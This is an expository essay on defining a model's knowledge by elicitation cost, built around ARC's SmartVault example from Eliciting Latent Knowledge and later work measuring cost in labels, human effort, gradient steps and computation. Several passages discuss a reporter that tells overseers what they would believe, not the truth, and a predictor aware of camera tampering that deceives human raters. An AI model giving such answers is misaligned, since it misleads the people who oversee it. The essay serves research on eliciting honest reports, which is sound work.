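# Choosing the units and threshold of elicitation cost in definitions of what a model knows

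## Defining knowledge by the cost of getting it out

An AI model learns by adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell what it has learned by reading those numbers. Under a cost-based definition, a model knows a fact if someone can get the fact out of it with little effort, such as with a well-chosen prompt or a short round of further training. The definition appeals to people who work on AI safety because a model may hold information that its ordinary outputs never show. It also bears on a debate in machine learning over whether extra training gives a model new abilities or brings out those it already had. But the definition can't settle disputed cases until someone chooses how to measure the effort and how much is too much.

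### The predictor and the reporter

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that guard a diamond. An AI system operates the actuators. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. The system searches through many sequences, a second model trained to imitate human judgments rates the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video is rated highest.

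The rating model can approve a bad plan because the footage is misleading. For example, a plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor forecast this footage correctly, which it could hardly have done without taking the tampering into account, so it seems to know about the tampering. But it outputs only video, and nobody has queried it about anything else.

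Christiano and colleagues make this more exact by supposing that the predictor uses a Bayesian network, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the actions, infers probabilities for the rest, and reads off the later footage. If it forecasts a diamond on camera *because* a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up in those inferred probabilities. They grant that real models are messier, but think a real predictor would probably still do something similar some of the time.

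Developers first train the predictor on a large body of data, a long stage called *pretraining*. They can then apply *fine-tuning*, a shorter training that starts from the pretrained parameters. To get at the predictor's information, Christiano and colleagues consider using fine-tuning to add a second output, the *reporter*, which draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can supply reliable answers only for scenes they understand, so the training would use easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly in scenes too complicated for people to follow. It may instead learn to give the answers its human evaluators would believe, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting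 Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can rule that out with certainty.

*ARC's first technical report*, the short notice in which the Alignment Research Center announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. The elicitation cost comes from this mapping, because the predictor's variables have no English labels and some process has to find out which of them correspond to "the diamond is on the pedestal".

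ARC's formal statement of the problem depends on what "knows" means. It starts from a model and its *loss*, the error score that training reduces. A solution must supply a modified model that can also answer questions, and a training method that uses a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and do about as well at the original task. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. Anyone can measure speed and loss, but checking the last condition requires a view on what the model knows, because a wrong answer may mean either that the reporter failed or that the predictor lacked the relevant knowledge.

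### The schema and its open choices

The cost-based view fits in one sentence. A model M knows X if some permitted procedure makes M report X with accuracy at least δ at cost at most b. If Π is the set of permitted procedures and c(π) is what procedure π costs, then the *elicitation cost* of X is

$$C_\delta(X \mid M) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\{\,c(\pi) : \mathrm{accuracy}_X(\pi(M)) \ge \delta\,\}$$

and M knows X exactly when this number is no larger than b. The letters come from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, who call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits, with access to the model's weights, reaches performance δ. Their cost is the length of a program. The schema leaves open what the cost is.

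X has to be a question whose answer varies from case to case. Suppose a thief tampered with the camera last Tuesday. A reporter that answers "yes" to everything gets this right at zero elicitation cost, but that is no reason to credit the predictor with knowledge. Over a thousand scenes, half of them with tampering, the same reporter scores 50%. For facts that never vary, such as the capital of France, the elicitation procedure must not contain the answer, so an experimenter fine-tunes the model on some capitals and tests it on others.

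Whether a predictor counts as knowing something depends on the choice of δ and b, even when the predictor itself stays the same. Suppose a reporter for one vault predictor needs training on 200 labelled scenes to reach 95% accuracy on new scenes, while a reporter for another needs 200,000. If δ is 95% and b is 1,000 labelled scenes, the first predictor knows where the diamond is and the second doesn't. If b is raised to a million, both do. If δ is instead lowered to 60%, the second may qualify even with b at 1,000.

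Four choices remain open: the *unit*, the *threshold* b, the *target accuracy* δ and the list of permitted procedures. The unit is the resource that c counts. Candidates include labelled examples, hours of human work, gradient steps (the small parameter adjustments that make up training), computation, added parameters, bits, and mixtures such as the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled way to fix a single pair of b and δ. The list of permitted procedures is easy to overlook because most experiments settle it by picking a method.

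Researchers make these choices in very different ways. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with latent knowledge of a term from a biomedical vocabulary if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier. Here the unit is a sampled answer and b is 50. This is reasonable for identifier codes, because a model will seldom produce the right code by luck. The same rule does not work for yes-or-no questions, because 50 answers from a model that is guessing will almost certainly include both yes and no. A value of b that works for one kind of fact can therefore be useless for another, even when the unit is the same.

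*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) measures computation instead, and its definitions show how the choice of permitted procedures affects what counts as knowledge. It defines a model's *explicit knowledge* as the set of questions the model will answer correctly, with high enough probability, by generating text within a fixed computation budget. The model's *implicit knowledge* is whatever an algorithm can answer within a fixed budget if it has access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. If a model learns in alignment training to refuse certain questions, those questions drop out of its explicit knowledge, but an algorithm that uses the probabilities may still recover the answers.

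*Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge by comparing two kinds of function that rank candidate answers to a factual question, one with access to the model's internals and one restricted to what the model expresses externally. In three language models, the internal method found more knowledge than any external one, with an average relative gap of 40%. Estimates of a model's knowledge will therefore be much lower if only questions and answers are permitted than if its internal states can also be read.

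### Elicitation and teaching

The schema is meant to distinguish *elicitation*, in which fine-tuning gets a model to express something it already has, from *teaching*, in which fine-tuning adds something the model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the usual measurements don't separate the two. Before fine-tuning, two models can score equally badly on a task, one because it lacks the ability and the other because it has the ability but doesn't show it. Both may then improve as they see more data, with accuracy rising and loss falling in much the same way, so an observer who looks only at the end result can't tell whether a model was taught or elicited.

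There are reasons to expect that elicitation cost can do better. Suppose a pretrained model already contains the right way of handling a task among 16 candidates, and each yes-or-no example rules out half of the remaining ones. Four examples then identify the right one, and a single, sufficiently informative example may be enough. In an illustration from Donoway and colleagues, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example shows a model that can already do the arithmetic which kind of reply the user wants.

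Teaching has no such shortcut. Suppose a model must see each of 100 concepts at least once, and examples arrive at random. Because repeats become more common as it goes, covering all 100 takes about 519 examples on average (roughly n log n for n concepts). Donoway and colleagues offer their toy models as illustrations, and real learning mixes elicitation and teaching. Still, the toy models explain why a low elicitation cost should be a sign that the model already had the knowledge.

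Experiments support this, at least in clear cases. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes only one example. The result covers several model families and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. More important for the definition, the paper's controlled experiments causally link this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Cost therefore tracks something about the model's history that an experimenter can establish separately, so the definition is more than a stipulation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* more cautiously describes a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching. That caution seems right, because the wide gap between clear cases leaves a lot of room in which to put b, and a model that has half of what a task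 requires will probably fall in that gap.

The distinction between bringing out a latent ability and teaching a new one also matters in practice. People with little money and data may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that the model already has. The barrier is higher and easier to predict if they have to teach it.

Without a limit on cost, the definition can't separate what a model knows from what it could be taught. Given enough labelled scenes and enough training, a network with random parameters can learn to say whether the diamond is on the pedestal, so if b is unlimited, the network would count as knowing this before training. The procedure doesn't even have to use M, because someone could train a new network from scratch as the reporter and ignore the predictor. This works for any model, so every model would count as knowing the answer to any question that training can answer.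 A sensible b therefore has to be lower than the cost of getting the answer without M.

Unlimited computation in the reporter causes the same problem, though less obviously. From a model's representation of a chess position, a reporter with unlimited time could work out who wins with perfect play, but the model does not know the winner just because it represents the position. Encryption is a problem for a definition based on what is *in* the model. If a model's parameters contained an encrypted encyclopedia, every fact in it would be present in some sense, but no feasible procedure would get one out. Under the cost-based definition, the model lacks the knowledge in both cases, which matches how people talk about what others know.

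Setting b to zero is no better. The vault predictor outputs only video, so it would count as knowing nothing about tampering, and the definition would fail on the example that motivated it.

### Knowledge as use

ARC's own account of knowledge, which does not mention cost, is in brief that a model knows X if it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues derive this from seven features that together strongly suggest knowledge. Four of them ensure that the question is clear, that the rival answers differ substantially, that people roughly understand the effects of the thing in question, and that the model understands how people talk about it. The other three concern how the model uses X. The best behaviour for the model must depend on X. Some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with X, and that correlation must be causally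 responsible for a lower loss. The model's output on the particular input must also get a significantly lower loss than it would have if X had been different.

The vault predictor passes this test because it forecasts one video if the camera is working and another if a thief has doctored it, and its forecasts are better as a result. The test doesn't involve a reporter or require choosing a number of examples or gradient steps.

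The two criteria can disagree. A predictor might rely on the tampering in every forecast but encode it so obscurely that a reporter would need millions of labelled scenes to decode it. The predictor then knows about the tampering by ARC's criterion, but not by a cost-based one with any modest b. The criteria can also disagree in the other direction. If the thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage is the same from then on whether or not the real diamond is still behind the screen. The predictor may still track the diamond because doing so was useful in ordinary scenes, and a reporter may need only a few labelled scenes to learn to read off its position. The cost-based definition counts this as knowledge, but ARC's last condition does not hold in that scene. ARC can fairly reply that it never meant the features as necessary conditions, and that the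 vault's owner needs to hear only about the screen to reject the plan.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, accepts two kinds of evidence that a model has a capability. Either methods that need few resources can elicit it, or the model solves another task that requires it.

The use-based criterion states no numbers, but applying it requires arbitrary thresholds for how robust the correlation must be and how much lower counts as "significantly" lower. Christiano and colleagues write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" and that they do not know how to test for their seven features in an arbitrary situation. For now they rely on human judgment, which they call unsatisfying, and they do not expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem.

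They put off the border cases because of how they work. One researcher, the builder, proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and another, the breaker, looks for a situation in which that method would fail. So far the breaker has always found one in which the model clearly knew a better answer than the one it gave. They argue that the field will have made significant progress by the time anyone has a method whose only failures are debatable. They also put off questions whose right answer is itself unclear, such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece within a minute.

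This is a good reason for someone looking for counterexamples, since one clear failure is enough to refute a method and the unclear cases can wait. It doesn't apply to someone trying to prove that the problem has no solution, because such proofs tend to depend on unclear cases. It also doesn't help with the claim that a round of fine-tuning taught a model nothing new, because that claim is about the boundary between what a model knows and doesn't know. Much of the experimental work of 2025 and 2026 makes claims of this kind.

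Under the cost-based definition, separating what a model knows from what it doesn't requires choosing a unit and a threshold. The unit ranks facts by how much it takes to elicit them, and different units may rank them differently. For example, a fact that takes only ten labelled examples to elicit may take thousands of gradient steps on those examples, so it could rank low by number of examples and high by number of steps. The threshold sets the point in the ranking beyond which facts no longer count as known, so the unit has to be chosen first.

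## Cost in labelled examples and human effort

Labelled examples are the easiest unit to start with because most fine-tuning experiments already report how many they used. A labelled example pairs an input with the right output, such as a vault scene with the answer to whether the diamond is there, or an exam problem with its solution. They are worth counting because a few examples cannot contain a broad skill. If a model trains on thirty solved algebra problems and can then solve hundreds of different problems, it must have had most of the skill beforehand.

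For given inputs and a given training method, training on n labels with k possible values each can produce at most kⁿ different results, because there are only kⁿ ways to assign the labels. Thirty yes-or-no labels therefore allow about a billion results, a tiny number compared with the behaviours that a network with billions of parameters could learn. If 30 labels are enough to reach the right behaviour, pretraining must have ruled out nearly all the others.

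### From a thousand examples to 29

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument of this kind in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They took 750 of the pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users.

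The LIMA result relies on a weak measure of success, because people can prefer a wrong answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3 8B, on the same 1,000 examples and compared it with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The specialised models did much better on objective tests. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the mathematics problems, even though many were incorrect. The LIMA result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn an assistant's manner from 1,000 examples, but weaker evidence about what the model knows. It can't settle whether a model knows mathematics, because the target accuracy δ has to refer to correct answers.

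*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used far fewer examples on a harder skill. It investigated whether the gains AI companies get from expensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic are new abilities or latent ones. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of language models, on *reasoning traces* from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. For the 32-billion-parameter version, 29 traces were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance. By comparison, *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained the same model on 1,000 R1 traces, from a dataset its makers designed to be economical.

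The figure of 29 is the cost of starting from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The cost from the end of pretraining could be higher. An experimenter also can't find the cost of a skill from one small trial. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) reports on two small models trained on another model's reasoning about competitive programming problems. As the amount of training data increased, their performance first fell and only later rose. An experimenter who stopped before it rose would have concluded that the examples were useless.

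### What one example can contain

Counting examples treats them all as equal, but some contain much more than others. Even within LIMA's training set, responses from wikiHow average 1,811 tokens, while those from the collection of language tasks average 92. A yes-or-no label contains even less.

This matters for the argument from kⁿ. Twenty-nine yes-or-no labels can carry at most 29 bits. Twenty-nine reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each contain 145,000 tokens, and at only one bit per token they carry 5,000 times as much information. They could include a good deal of instruction in how to reason, so the small number of examples does not by itself show that the model could already do it.

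However, the length of a trace is a poor substitute for the count, because a trace twice as long may have no more useful content. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) points out that traces often contain redundant steps, and proposes cutting whole stretches so that models learn more from fewer traces.

Three other findings are better evidence that the 29 traces elicited a skill the model already had. The same traces did little for much smaller models. If the traces contained the skill, they should have helped those models too. Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for the source of backtracking, the habit of stopping to reconsider a line of reasoning. They found that the base model already had internal representations that later reasoning training used for backtracking, although they could not say exactly what concept those representations stand for. *Hint Tuning* (2026)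 found that a model learns markedly more from its own traces than from a stronger model's. If the traces were the source of the skill, we would expect the stronger model's traces to teach more.

Donoway and colleagues analyse a simple case, which they call *hypothesis collapse*, that shows how widely the information a label supplies can vary. In the earlier example, each yes-or-no label halved the set of candidates, which began with 16 rules. With 1,024 equally likely rules, the uncertainty about which is right is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, so ten such labels identify it. But if a question has 1,024 possible answers and each rule predicts a different one, a single label supplies all 10 bits.

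Poorly chosen questions require many more labels. If only one rule predicts "yes" for each question and the other 1,023 predict "no", each "no" eliminates a single rule, so going through them one at a time takes about 512 labels on average. If the first answer is "yes", though, that one label removes all 10 bits of uncertainty. This is why Donoway and colleagues reject the common belief that a yes-or-no label can never resolve more than one bit of uncertainty about a rule. The first question has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of a "yes", however, so its label gives only about 0.011 bits on average.

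So the same rule, in the same model, may take one label, ten or 512 to elicit. Elicitation cost is defined as the *least* amount that works, but an experimenter who already knows the right rule can exploit this by going straight to the question whose answer is "yes" and reporting an elicitation cost of one label. Almost all the information then comes from the choice of question, which the count leaves out. To prevent this, the experimenter has to choose examples without using the answers, for instance at random, and report the average number needed.

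Experiments come close to the loophole whenever researchers select their data carefully. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style, and again on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on the filtered set scored half a point higher on a six-point scale of helpfulness. Both sets contain 2,000 examples, so counting examples leaves out the work that went into the filters.

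### Elicitation without any labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got rid of outside labels altogether. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, has a model label its own training data. It starts with a set of claims, such as "this solution to the problem is correct", and looks for an assignment of true and false to the whole set that scores well on

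$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

Here P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the rest of the labelled set. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

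Trying every assignment is impossible, so the search goes step by step. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the current set, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the new labels if they raise the score, and sometimes even if they lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck on early mistakes. The probability of keeping labels that lower the score shrinks as the search proceeds. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

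The results are close to those of ordinary training. A Llama model trained on its own labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% when trained on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Without any of this training, the models' answers to direct questions were close to guessing, with accuracy between 48% and 60% on the benchmarks. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the model reached 68.0% after training on its own labels and 65.5% after training on labels from crowd workers.

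If the threshold is measured in labels, the models count as having these abilities at any threshold, even b = 0, because eliciting them takes no labels. It does take computation. For sets of 128 claims, the search averaged 2.0 to 3.9 steps per claim, depending on the task, or at most about 500 steps per set.

A feasible amount of computation can replace labels only if the model already has something close to the concept. Without a helpful model, the search would be hopeless. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) analyses a method that tries out labellings of a large unlabelled set to find the one that gives the fewest errors on a small labelled set. There are 2ⁿ labellings of n yes-or-no examples, or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 examples, and no constant-factor increase in computing speed makes the problem manageable as n grows. The two searches have different goals, since Wen and colleagues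 settle for a good labelling and Makrehchi considers the best one, but the gap between 500 steps and 10³⁸ labellings is still a measure of how much the pretrained model guides the search.

Methods that use no labels still rely on human input. Here, people chose the claims, wrote the question and supplied the rule about contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods work because they favour labellings that are easy to compress given what the pretrained model has learned. It calls the search itself unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised. *Position* (2026) makes a similar complaint about "unlabelled" training in computer vision, where human supervision enters through the choice of data and training objectives.

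The method also fails to elicit some things a model plainly knows. Wen and colleagues built a set of pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. Any modern language model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", and a few labelled pairs would probably have shown that this was what mattered. In cases like this, labels specify which question the model should answer. A threshold of zero would therefore exclude such knowledge only because the question was unclear.

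An unclear question can also lead the search to the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of related methods on data in which something other than truth stood out. One dataset contained comments by politicians and others that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning, even with a prompt about accuracy. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same label, and when the data mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. None was reliable across these challenges. In the vault, what a human observer would believe might stand out more than the truth, and a label-free search that settled on this would produce the reporter that Christiano and colleagues fear.

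A direct question is enough to elicit some kinds of knowledge. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses from a model to infer its underlying estimate of how likely an event was, then checked how much of this estimate's predictive value a single question about the probability could recover. The question recovered over 90% of it for the best models and much less for weaker ones.

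### Counting human effort instead

One reason to count human effort is that labels are scarce where people can't easily check the answer. People can label thousands of film reviews as positive or negative in an afternoon. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) gives the contrasting example of security flaws in complicated software written by an AI. A model may know where the flaws are, but reliable examples of secure code and subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive to produce.

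Counting labels can rank facts in the opposite order from counting hours of work. Suppose a reporter on security flaws needs 50 labels that each take an expert ten hours, and a reporter on sarcasm needs 5,000 labels that each take ten seconds. The first needs 500 hours of work and the second about 14. With a threshold of 100 labels, the model counts as knowing about the flaws but not the sarcasm, and with a threshold of 100 hours, the result is reversed.

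Unlike a label count, a measure of effort can also account for the choice between a few good labels and many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice by training the language model Llama-3 8B on tasks with two possible answers. They priced a correct label at one dollar and, in their main comparison, a less reliable one at ten cents. These prices are fictitious, and Mallen and Belrose expect real labels in difficult fields to cost far more. The cheap labels came from a much smaller model, which stood in for an unreliable labeller. They trained Llama first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones, and counted every label towards the budget, including those used only to decide when to stop training.

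The table gives the best accuracy reached at each budget, averaged over three tasks that test common sense. In the last column, each question came with two labelled examples in the prompt.

| Budget | Cheap labels as a share of the best mix | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
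| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget ranges. A small budget should all go on cheap labels, because even these will be too few for training to level off. A large budget should all go on good labels. In between, it is best to buy cheap labels until they stop helping, then spend the rest on good ones.

The middle rows show that similar numbers of labels can differ greatly in cost. If the whole budget goes on labels, the best mix at $257 contains roughly 135 good labels and 1,200 cheap ones, and the best mix at $1,025 contains roughly 980 good and 420 cheap. Both mixes total around 1,400 labels, but the second costs four times as much and gets five points more accuracy without the examples in the prompt.

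Examples in the prompt improve results by up to five points at the same budget, and unreliable labels there worked about as well as correct ones. Mallen and Belrose suggest that the examples make the task more salient to the model. This fits the case of the sun poems, where the model needed to learn which question it was answering. Correct labels did make a substantial difference in the fine-tuning data.

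The small model that produced the cheap labels was trained on 8,000 correct ones. These would have cost $8,000 at the experiment's own rate, but the price of the cheap labels doesn't include them. The omission doesn't matter if the small model is only a stand-in for a careless person, but it would matter to anyone who used the same method to measure what a model knows, because a label's price may not reflect all the human effort behind it.

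Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that it can be unclear whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches one. They argue that their tasks are best understood as elicitation, because a few dozen or a few hundred question-and-answer pairs often let the model answer new questions on unrelated subjects with some accuracy. They think the best explanation is that the pretrained weights already come close to encoding the function from questions to correct answers, and that fine-tuning causes the model to output those answers. The argument is convincing for the first few hundred labels, but less so for the improvement from 82% to 87%, which took thousands. Here too, whether the model counts as knowing the answers depends on δ. If δ is 75%, $65 is enough to elicit them, but if δ is 85%, even $1,025 is not.

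Later work has tried to get more from each hour of human effort. Mallen and Belrose had already found that spending good labels on the examples the model is least sure of can help, raising accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) applied the same idea to a task that few people are qualified to label. When the model was first trained on synthetic data, 200 pairs of passages chosen for its uncertainty gave a score of 84.58, against 84.44 for the full set of annotated pairs and 83.54 for 200 pairs chosen at random. Without the preliminary training, choosing uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random. The annotators also corrected a draft by the model, so each pair took less work than annotating it from scratch.

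Another way to save effort is to use labels from easier questions. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal states, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, which anyone can check. They then applied the probe to harder material and found it no more dependable than the methods without labels.

Label-free methods also cannot always replace human labels. Wen and colleagues trained *reward models*, which score an assistant's replies, from Anthropic's Claude models. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 examples without human labels did better on average than one trained on 512 examples with them. One trained on 5,000 human-labelled examples did better still, and it reached 66% accuracy on two difficult sets of comparisons where most of the other reward models were close to chance. The ability to judge these comparisons would therefore count as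 known if the threshold were several thousand human labels, but not if it were 512.

### Errors and the hardest cases

For ARC's problem, the number of labels needed also determines how accurate they must be. When a labeller is confident but wrong, a reporter that predicts what people would believe matches the label and an honest one doesn't, so each such error favours the dishonest reporter in training. Christiano and colleagues reason that if the honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples, any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 labels would contain one error on average and have about a 37% chance of containing none. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of having no errors rises to about 90%.

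Effort therefore grows faster than the number of labels. Suppose one look at a scene has a 1 in 10 chance of error, and each further independent look divides that chance by ten. For a reporter that needs ten labels, an error rate of 1 in 100 could be enough, which takes two looks per scene, or 20 in all. A reporter that needs 10,000 labels with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 requires five looks per scene, or 50,000 in all. That is 2,500 times as much work for 1,000 times as many labels. Even this estimate is optimistic, because tampering that fools one person will tend to fool the next.

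Christiano and colleagues think labelling errors are easier to handle than the problem that training tends to favour the wrong reporter even when the data is perfect. Labellers could decline to judge when they aren't sure, and an AI critic could point out how they might be mistaken. Developers could also find the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour and check or discard only those, so they wouldn't need to take extreme care with every example.

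The obvious remedy is to make the reporter learn from fewer examples, but they warn that some ways of doing this are dangerous. For instance, if the reporter learns quickly because it shares parameters with the predictor, the dishonest reporter may become easier to learn too. They expect that the reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those in which an honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor.

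This is a serious problem for a low threshold in labels. The predictor would not count as knowing about the tampering in those cases, which are the ones ARC's work is about, so a reporter that failed to report it would not be at fault under the definition. Raising b to 100,000 labels might include these cases, but it would also count as knowledge many things that a model could simply learn from 100,000 examples.

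### Whose effort, and with what tools

Human effort depends on who does the labelling and what tools they have, a drawback that a label count mostly avoids. A security expert may find in an hour a flaw that a novice would never find, and the Latin scholars saved work because a model had written their first drafts. If better tools cut the time needed to label an example from ten hours to ten minutes, a model can go from not knowing about a flaw to knowing about it without any change in its parameters, which is a strange result for a definition of knowledge.

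Wen and colleagues provide an extreme case. They trained a model to tell which of two blog posts a man had written and which a woman, a task on which five human annotators averaged 60%. The annotators' labels for the training examples were right only 53.8% of the time, so no reasonable amount of their effort would have produced a good training set. The researchers had reliable labels anyway, because the bloggers had stated their gender. The same knowledge was out of reach for the annotators and nearly free for anyone with the bloggers' profiles. (The label-free method got 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on correct labels.)

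Someone who wants the definition for oversight can accept all this, because a definition made for overseers should change when their abilities change. The owner of the vault wants to know whether her own staff, with the tools they have, can get the truth about the diamond out of the predictor before she approves a plan. It doesn't help her that a better-equipped team could. Statements about knowledge then have to name the overseer, as in "this model knows X for this team".

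The reply holds for decisions about oversight but not for claims about training. Whether fine-tuning taught a model anything depends on what the model was like before and after, not on how skilled the labellers were. A plain count of labels, drawn at random and of a stated kind, is therefore the better of the two measures for claims about training.

Tools can also supply knowledge that the predictor lacks. Christiano and colleagues consider giving labellers AI assistants that help them understand scenes too complicated to follow alone. If an assistant can work out whether the diamond is there, labelling takes little human effort for any predictor, including one that has learned nothing about diamonds. The low effort then reflects what the assistant knows. Christiano and colleagues also think it plausible that an assistant able to teach people everything the predictor has learned would take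 much more computation to train than the predictor did. If only human hours are counted, elicitation with such an assistant could appear to take almost no effort.

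## Cost in gradient steps and computation

The natural way to account for an AI assistant's work is to count the machine's computation as well. Researchers usually count either gradient steps or arithmetic operations.

### Gradient steps

In one gradient step, the model makes predictions on a *batch* of examples, and the training program measures the loss and calculates the *gradient*, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. In the simplest case the update is

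$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the *learning rate*, which scales the move.

Steps are easy to count, because training software logs them, and the count doesn't depend on the labellers' skill. A better reason to count them is that they limit how far the parameters can move. If the software caps the length of every gradient at G, as it often does, then T steps with learning rate η can move the parameters at most ηGT from their pretrained values. A model that answers correctly after 50 small steps therefore has almost the same parameters as before, which suggests that it learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Christiano and colleagues use a related idea when they list early stopping, which ends training after fewer steps, among the ways to penalize complicated reporters. They also explain that if the predictor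 is big enough, the honest reporter may be more complicated than one that says what people would believe, in which case early stopping favours the wrong one.

The number of steps is an unreliable measure of cost because a step has no fixed size. If each step removes 1% of the remaining error, cutting the error to a hundredth of its original size takes 459 steps. If a learning rate ten times as high removes 10% per step, it takes 44. Batch size also matters, because a step on 1,000 examples uses a hundred times as much data as a step on ten. The *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, matters too. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, while the popular optimizer Adam rescales the updates so that parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones.

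A count of gradient steps is informative only if the experimenter fixes the optimizer, the learning rate and the batch size in advance. Elicitation cost is the *least* amount that works, so an experimenter who is free to choose these settings should use the ones that need the fewest steps. The count can then fall to one. If the loss is a quadratic bowl, Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, reaches the bottom in a single step from any starting point, but that step takes much more computation than a gradient step. Fixing the settings prevents this, but two laboratories that fix them differently can't compare their results.

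Distance is a flawed measure because the parameters can move a long way without changing what the model knows. In many networks, for example, someone can double the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without changing any output. Counting gradient steps also leaves out everything except training, so a fact that appears once in a billion sampled answers takes zero steps to elicit.

### Counting operations

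Computation is usually measured in *floating-point operations*, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A common approximation for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To process one token, a typical language model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Calculating the gradient takes about four more. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which is small for short texts.

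Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.5 million tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under three minutes. If the tokens come from 1,000 examples of 1,500 tokens each, training takes 100 gradient steps with batches of 10 examples but only 10 steps with batches of 100, for the same number of operations.

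Generating text needs no gradient, so it takes only about 2N operations per token. A ten-token answer from the same model takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, and the fine-tuning run uses as many operations as 450,000 such answers.

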